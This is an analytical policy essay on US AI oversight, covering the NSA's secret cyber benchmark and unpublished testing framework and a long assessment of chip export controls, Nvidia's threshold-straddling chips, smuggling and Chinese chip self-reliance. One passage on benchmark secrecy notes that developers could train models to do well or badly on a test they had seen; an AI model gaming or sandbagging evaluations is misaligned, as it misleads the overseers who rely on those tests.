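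The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. It also does not require developers to fix the problems the government finds. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points to other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to identify the risks.

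Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. Still, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any future mandatory system would need as its foundation a government benchmark that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

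### How voluntary is it?

The process is only partly voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, but it cannot stop the NSA from classing the model as covered. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides this with a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray says developers may not know in advance whether their models will be covered, and expects that if most companies take part, the rest may face informal pressure to join.

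OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a company delaying a general release. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI made the model generally available 13 days later, on 9 July, after the administration had approved it.

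OpenAI probably didn't wait because of a test result. The Commerce Department had placed the export controls on Anthropic's models only two weeks before the limited launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes those controls as an implicit threat to every other developer and calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The government may have given OpenAI more to lose by releasing the model, rather than shown that the model had a fault. The 13 days could still have made the release safer, but neither OpenAI nor the government has publicly shown what the review found or what changed because of it.

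### The unpublished framework

The order required the agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for access. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

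The White House did not plan to publish its framework for testing AI models, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders can partly infer the contents from the order, which calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, untrustworthy insiders and protecting companies' intellectual property. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has a particular interest in the last question after losing access that autumn.

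In August the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, Defense One reported. This is a serious gap, because testing before release should matter most for models that nobody can recall. The exclusion may reflect a practical difficulty, since a 30-day review does little good if a foreign developer ignores it and publishes anyway, but American companies release open-weight models too.

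It is also unclear how much testing has happened under the framework. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with frontier companies but did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

### Should the NSA check its own work?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the agency overlooks an important hacking technique when designing the benchmark, it will probably overlook it again when applying the result.

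The NSA designs the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and its director must consult other officials, but they all belong to one administration and the director makes the final decision. Many safety regulators also write and apply standards, but they usually publish them, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. The NSA's threshold is hard for companies to challenge because they have not seen it.

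The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency has been trying out versions of Mythos on American military networks and studying how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A spy agency that finds a powerful hacking ability in a model may be less eager than a civilian tester to see the developer remove it. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers may be reluctant to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

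There is a reasonable security case for giving the NSA this role and keeping its tests secret. The agency knows more than almost anyone about how advanced hackers work. Defense One (2026) reported that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, called it "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. A realistic test of such tools may use attack methods or software flaws that are not public, and publishing the test would reveal them to attackers. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on a test they had seen. Even Ted Budd, the senator who wants the US centre to publish again, accepts in his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that foreign states may try to steal AI technology or sabotage it with corrupted data.

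Secrecy does not remove every security risk, however. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The security case also applies mainly to the benchmark, which the order classifies, and not to the framework, which it leaves unclassified. A White House official defended withholding the framework by telling Axios that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is not a security argument. Rules on how long a review lasts, or on who may see a company's secrets, would be of little use to a hacker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling".

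Liu proposes keeping the benchmark secret but having outside assessors check it. The defence department would appoint research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do for cloud services that independent assessors have examined. The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they depend on money from the defence department rather than from AI developers. Because the NSA is part of that department, the centres would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist pressure from the agency. Using them would also add time and cost to a review with only 30 days to run.

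Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Nobody outside the process can tell why one bank or utility gets early access to a powerful model and its competitor does not. Publishing the criteria would do little harm to security and would make favouritism easier to spot.

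## The case that chip controls hold China back and buy time

Supporters of export controls argue that restricting chips is the United States' best means of influencing Chinese developers, who need chips but don't have to show their models to the US centre or the NSA. Software, research papers and experienced engineers cross borders easily, but chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them.

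Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these companies can largely decide who gets advanced chips.

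### What supporters want the lead for

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS restricted sales to the whole country because China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which buyers work for the armed forces.

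Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had set a broader aim in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports the controls partly for another reason. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that well-enforced controls could give the United States a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it to learn how their models work inside before building much more powerful ones. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues more broadly that if democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking machines for a few years, they can build powerful AI more carefully and still get there first. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its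 Chinese competitors.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited sales of one older Nvidia chip, the H200, would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The wide ranges show how uncertain the estimates are, but even in the case most favourable to selling the H200, the US advantage shrinks greatly.

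### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Under the 2022 rule, BIS reviewed most applications to send controlled chips to China with a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant could show a good reason to approve them.

An ordinary export law would not cover most AI chips, because they are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. BIS covers them with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machinery. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these. Under the same rule, a Chinese company that designs a powerful chip with American software needs a licence to send the design to TSMC.

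BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a threat. Sellers need a licence to supply them with many goods that others can buy without one. In October 2022, BIS extended the controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including some that it linked to supercomputers for nuclear weapons work.

A company can easily evade a list of names by setting up a subsidiary with a new name in another country. In 2023 BIS therefore began to look at where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. For example, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, BIS would probably not let an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia have an H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but would probably let a French company's subsidiary there have one.

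These measures would soon achieve little if China could make equally good chips itself, so the United States also restricts what China needs to make them. The 2022 rule covered machines for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make such chips, even if they did not know what the chips were for. In December 2024, BIS added HBM and extended its controls to more foreign-made machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The HBM control matters because a fast processor is of limited use if its memory cannot keep up. BIS added about 140 names to the Entity List at the same time.

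### Why the H20 fell just below the line

Since 2023, BIS has mainly used two numbers, defined in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), to decide which chips are powerful enough to control.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. It is the chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers multiplied. The basic step in AI computing, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, counts as two operations. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can use several lengths, the highest result counts.

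Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced processing silicon in square millimetres. It roughly measures how modern a chip is, because newer designs and factories fit more computing into the same space.

For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 thresholds were:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence, usually refused |
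| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice and a quicker review |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice and a quicker review |

The next table applies them to three Nvidia chips. The speeds and areas are Nvidia's figures for the A100 and H100. The speed of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, comes from Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs*.

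| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Full licence |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Full licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | No licence |

The H20's TPP was 32 points, or just over 1%, below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP was still above 1,600, it also needed a performance density below 3.2 to avoid a review. Nvidia achieved this by keeping the H100's large piece of silicon and cutting its performance by 85%. The H20 would have needed a review if it had delivered the same performance on a piece smaller than 740 square millimetres. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* describes the company as "perfectly straddling the line".

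A chip as slow as the H20 is poorly suited to training a model but can be good for running a finished one. IFP explains that training usually depends on processing speed, while running a model usually depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. The 2023 export thresholds did not account for memory.

The limits also apply to one chip, or one circuit board, at a time. Developers connect thousands of chips, so they care about how much computing they get for their money. On paper, about seven H20s can do as much arithmetic as one H100. A limit on each chip makes a large cluster more expensive, because it needs more hardware, electricity and networking, but does not cap the cluster's size.

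### Four years of changing rules

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to stay within the rules. Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it combined high processing performance with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on the A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the H800 was on the market for almost seven months before the United States blocked it. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which alarmed Washington in early 2025, largely on H800s and H20s.

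In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to use a middleman.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different limits on advanced chip imports, and controlled the trained parameters of some advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced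 that it would not enforce it.

The new administration also changed its mind about the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, which stopped sales to China. In July it said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and better memory. It is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 by the government's own measure.

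IFP had argued against this a day earlier. It estimated that with H200s, a Chinese company could build a training cluster as powerful as the best American ones for about 50% more money. Trump had refused to sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but withholding only the fastest chips holds China back less than it seems to if buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. BIS now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that the Chinese buyer will keep out unauthorised users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

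Sales of a chip to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of its sales in the United States. This is a loose limit. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell 500,000 to China, which together would have as much processing performance as 3.3 million H20s. The limit guarantees that the United States gets more of each chip than China, but not that the American lead stays as large as supporters of the controls want.

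BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

### Chips for rent

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in a foreign data centre. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSET pointed out this gap in 2023 and expected the government to deal with it within about a year.

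BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

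That is small by the standards of the leading American companies. In June 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had 150,000 H100s in its Colossus cluster, about 200 times as many. But it is enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 750 such chips could provide in about five months.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would therefore seem to fall outside the rule. It could not easily train one large model on those chips, but it could run a finished model on them for customers.

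The rule also requires a licence when a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later takes on a large Chinese customer. Centres that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright.

Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption could be hard to police, since a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. An operator would have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

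Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The commerce secretary can add other countries to the list. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

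BIS did not write the rule. Its announcement, BIS (2026), credits the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before. It may mean that BIS was less keen on the rule than the White House was. If so, the rule's effect will depend a good deal on how readily BIS grants licences.

### How BIS enforces the controls

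BIS cannot inspect every shipment, so it relies on sellers to check their customers. A company breaks the law if it sells chips knowing that they will, or probably will, go somewhere forbidden. If one employee knows, the law treats the company as knowing. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale.

This gives companies a reason not to ask questions, so BIS publishes warning signs that they must not ignore. For example, a chip factory has to investigate if a customer's design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The factory may have little other evidence, because it usually relies on the customer to say how powerful the finished chip will be.

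Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from TSMC. IFP reported that the American government was considering fining TSMC $1 billion. In January 2025, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories to assume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows those grounds for designers in riskier countries.

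Finished chips are harder to track once a foreign buyer has them. American officials are looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If proved, a single case of that size would offset a great deal of careful licensing.

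Under the November rule, the United States may pressure governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from their countries or making it harder for anyone there to buy chips. These threats may work on Malaysia or Singapore, which want American chips and trade, but they also give those countries a reason to resent the system they are supposed to help enforce.

Timing is another difficulty. Exporters complained in 2022 that they had no time to prepare, and BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts. The new rule involves the same trade-off because it gives existing data centres 90 days, which Chinese developers can use to finish training runs.

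### From a lead to more caution

The military case for chip controls requires only that China have less compute, while Amodei's case also requires the leader to give up part of its lead.

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader does this of its own accord, because its safety level is its gap over the runner-up divided by its enmity (at most 1). But the runner-up is the nearest rival of any nationality. Suppose the leading American company has a capability of 1, a second American company 0.9 and the best Chinese company 0.8, with enmity at 0.5. Chip controls then push the Chinese company down to 0.4. The leader's safety level would be:

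| | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| American companies race each other | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| American companies agree not to undercut each other | 0.4 | 1 |

If the American companies race each other, the controls make no difference to safety, because the leader is still only 0.1 ahead of its neighbour. But if the Americans cooperate, the controls raise their precautions from moderate to complete. Chip controls are therefore worth much more when combined with cooperation at home. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes combining the two, with a common legal framework to restrain the race between companies in democracies and chip controls to hold back the autocracies.

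A compute advantage is also hard to convert into a lead in time. If the compute used for leading models grows fourfold each year in both countries, China would be one year behind with a quarter of America's compute and two years behind with a sixteenth. IFP's figure of a 21- to 49-fold advantage would then mean a lead of more than two years, and a 1.2-fold advantage would mean less than two months. The real lag could be much shorter, because a follower can copy published methods, avoid the leader's mistakes or concentrate its chips in one company.

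To use that time to make AI safer, the leading companies or their government would have to do three things that chip controls do not do. They would need a reliable estimate of their lead, so that they knew how long they could wait without losing it. They would have to protect their models from theft, since a spy who copied a model's parameters could wipe out the lead in a day. They would also have to decide in advance which models to hold back, what work to do in the meantime, and what results would justify going ahead. Otherwise a company could use all the extra time to build more powerful models.

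Amodei is more specific than most supporters of the controls about how to use the lead. He wants work done mainly on understanding what happens inside a model, and he gives a rough estimate of how much time that work might get. He says less about who would decide how much of the lead to use.

Caution does not appear in most of the other arguments for the controls. IFP lists three benefits of a large compute advantage: training better models, supporting more AI companies, and running more AI systems. It adds that running more systems could speed up AI research and so extend the lead. In January 2026, BIS wrote of maintaining America's "technological superiority". These are consistent reasons to want a lead, but they are reasons to go faster. A government that adopted the controls for these reasons would have no particular plan to slow down once the controls worked.

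Even if the leader shows no restraint, a lead can improve safety somewhat by giving defenders time to prepare before Chinese open-weight models catch up. Chip controls would help defenders if the controls lengthened the four-to-seven-month lag in cyber abilities that the AI Security Institute measured. They would do nothing about dangers from the leading models themselves, because no one is further ahead to warn of those dangers.

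## The case that chip controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Opponents of chip controls say that the lead they give America is temporary. A Chinese company that cannot rely on American chips has to buy Chinese ones, and its money and experience help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued this for years, and some US officials partly agree. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". On the Chinese side, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) cites experts who warn that American pressure could hasten the move to domestic chips.

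Nvidia wants to sell chips and Beijing wants the controls gone, so neither is neutral. But if they are right that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, the controls also reduce American leverage, because China would have less to lose by breaking an agreement on AI if it made its own chips.

### Why a ban can create customers

A new chipmaker struggles to find its first customers. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a programming system that Nvidia has been improving for almost 20 years. A developer that moves to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, has to rewrite and retest much of its code and put up with faults that Nvidia fixed long ago. While Nvidia's chips are easy to buy, no single developer has much reason to switch, so Huawei doesn't get the users who would find the faults in Ascend.

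Suppose switching to Huawei's chips would cost a Chinese developer 30% as much as losing Nvidia's chips with no alternative ready. It should switch in advance if it thinks the chance of a US ban is above 30%. The risk of a ban can therefore create customers for Huawei even while Nvidia's sales are legal. The US government's reversals on the H20 and H200 in 2025 are unlikely to have reassured Chinese developers. A developer that has already paid to switch also has less reason to go back when the rules loosen.

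### Nvidia's falling share

Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (Associated Press, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, said its share had fallen to 55% by 2025 (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese makers will have half the market in 2026 (*China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*). Huawei and a smaller rival, Cambricon, lead the Chinese makers (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, 2026).

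However, market share is a poor measure of self-reliance. Suppose Chinese buyers get 95 chips from Nvidia and 5 from Chinese makers, and the US government then blocks 90 of Nvidia's. The domestic share rises from 5% to 50%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before.

Smuggling makes the figures even less reliable. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that would be a million chips. Part of the evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China, because many servers pass through other countries on the way. Some of those are ordinary servers that need no licence, so the gap does not measure smuggling directly. But if market researchers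 miss even some of the smuggled chips, Nvidia's real share is higher than they think.

### Beijing turns chips away

The Chinese government has also kept American chips out. It has urged companies to use domestic chips and has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. IFP had projected that Chinese companies would have access to overseas computing power equal to about a million H100s at the end of 2026. Since an H200 matches an H100 in processing performance, this shipment would have added more than half that amount. The government must care a great deal about its own chipmakers to turn away so much compute during a shortage.

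In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipments to China of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

This weakens the case for lifting the controls, since Nvidia may not get its old market back. Opponents of the controls can reply that the controls pushed Beijing into this policy. Beijing had begun to favour domestic chips by the time Trump allowed the H200. That timing is consistent with their argument, but equally consistent with Beijing having always meant to drop Nvidia once Huawei's chips were good enough.

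### DeepSeek runs a model on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek offers the best recent evidence that Chinese chips can do useful work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for an answer to begin, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

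Those are good speeds for such long requests, though DeepSeek chose the sample, and the system had already processed and stored most of the input. The figures also come from running a finished model, so they do not show that DeepSeek could train its next one on Ascend chips. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

The release of the software may matter more than the speeds. Anyone can use it, so the next Chinese company to try Ascend will not have to solve all the same problems. DeepSeek has therefore lowered the cost of switching for everyone else. In the earlier example, if that cost falls from 30 to 10, a 10% risk of a ban is enough to justify switching.

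Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the partnership as a trade. DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to show what its chips can do. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. This is close to what Huang warned about, although DeepSeek has not committed to Huawei alone, since its software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

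### Full factories

Chinese chipmakers now cannot make enough chips to meet demand. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The analyst expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI to suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

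The argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers by guaranteeing them a market is weaker when their factories are already full. Extra demand cannot make a full factory produce more this year. It can raise prices and help pay for new factories, but those need machines that the United States and its allies restrict.

Chinese factories also waste a lot of what they make. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes on older ones, and each pass is another chance to ruin the chip. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips, meaning the share that work, had risen to about 40%, from 20% a year earlier. That improvement doubles output without any new equipment, and raising the yield to 80% would double it again.

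Huawei does not publish its output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate is old, and it came from the agency that runs the controls. It also does not show how many chips Huawei could assemble from the two million dies it had obtained from TSMC through shell companies. Because some Chinese-branded chips may contain those dies, they may not be evidence of progress in Chinese manufacturing.

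Memory may be the tighter limit. China's memory companies had a record year in 2026, but none yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with HBM it calls its own, but has not said who makes it. The memory may come from a stockpile, in which case Huawei's output could fall when the stockpile runs out. If a Chinese supplier makes it instead, the December 2024 controls on HBM are already becoming less effective.

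### Do controls make Chinese firms more inventive?

Economists have studied older American controls more closely than the chip rules, and their results conflict. The best evidence for opponents of chip controls is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The paper compares firms that lost access to controlled goods with firms that depended on very similar goods that the rule narrowly left out. The affected firms sharply reduced imports of the controlled goods, but raised research spending by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. Their patents on unrelated subjects also increased, so they were doing more than copying the products they could no longer buy.

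*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no such effect. It compared Chinese companies on the Entity List, the American blacklist, with similar firms, using data from 2015 to 2022. The listed companies did not increase their research spending, either in total or relative to their size. *Technological Decoupling?*, by World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that sanctions reduced patenting by Chinese firms with American collaborators and by American firms with Chinese ones.

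These results may be compatible. A firm that loses a component knows what it has to replace and can hire engineers to work on it, but if it also loses its research partners, it has lost some of the people who would have helped. The chip controls cause both kinds of loss, since they restrict products and stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in China before and after American restrictions, in the technologies they targeted and in others. American applications fell by 12% to 40% in the targeted fields relative to the others, while applications from Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly.

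This evidence does not show what happened to AI chips, because research spending and patents measure effort better than success. A firm can double its research budget and still be unable to make HBM.

### The cost to American companies

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, provide the most detailed account of American losses. They matched the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies and institutions to its control lists with records of who supplied whom. They then compared the American suppliers of those companies with other American firms of similar size in the same industry.

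Share prices of the affected suppliers fell 2.5% more than expected after the announcements, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and the group $130 billion. Revenue, profits and employment also fell. The suppliers stopped selling to some Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, they did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries to make up for the lost sales.

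The Chinese side adapted better. Listed companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing non-US suppliers earned more. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted sales several years later. This is good evidence that Chinese companies replaced US suppliers, but also that controls work badly when allies do not join them.

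Lost revenue matters to the race only if companies do less research as a result. If a company always spends a fifth of its revenue on research, losing $10 billion in Chinese sales cuts its research spending by $2 billion. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, models revenue, research spending and jobs at American chip companies in four cases, from restrictions on listed companies alone to a complete ban on selling chips to China.

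The argument is hard to apply to Nvidia at present. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just risen by 103%. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $57 billion, so the increase implies about $116 billion, and $2.4 billion in Chinese sales would be only 2% of that. Buyers outside China want almost every AI chip that Nvidia can make.

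CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the controls had hurt their ability to innovate. Companies affected by the October 2022 rules increased research spending and patenting more than the others. CSIS suggests the AI boom may explain this, since these companies were selling to a fast-growing market. Without the controls they might have done even better, and a slump in AI spending would make the Chinese market matter much more.

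The makers of chipmaking machines have more to lose. Several American ones have earned a third or more of their revenue in China in recent years. Supporters of the controls tend to regard the limits on these machines as the most valuable part of the policy, but those limits are probably also among the most expensive for the companies affected.

### China's own export controls

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, along with magnets that contain them. This was mainly a response to Trump's tariffs, so the chip controls are not responsible for all the resulting harm.

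The next round had more to do with technology. In late September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its export controls and announced a rule much like the American one on foreign-made goods. The rule would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and uses in advanced chips would have faced closer scrutiny. Both governments suspended these measures for a year that November, but China kept its April controls.

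Such pressure can weaken the chip controls directly. Lutnick said in July 2025 that letting Nvidia sell the H20 again was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. If so, China used its dominance of the magnet supply to get the US to relax a chip restriction.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover installing restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Companies have had to register some transfers since the announcement, while the government prepares final rules.

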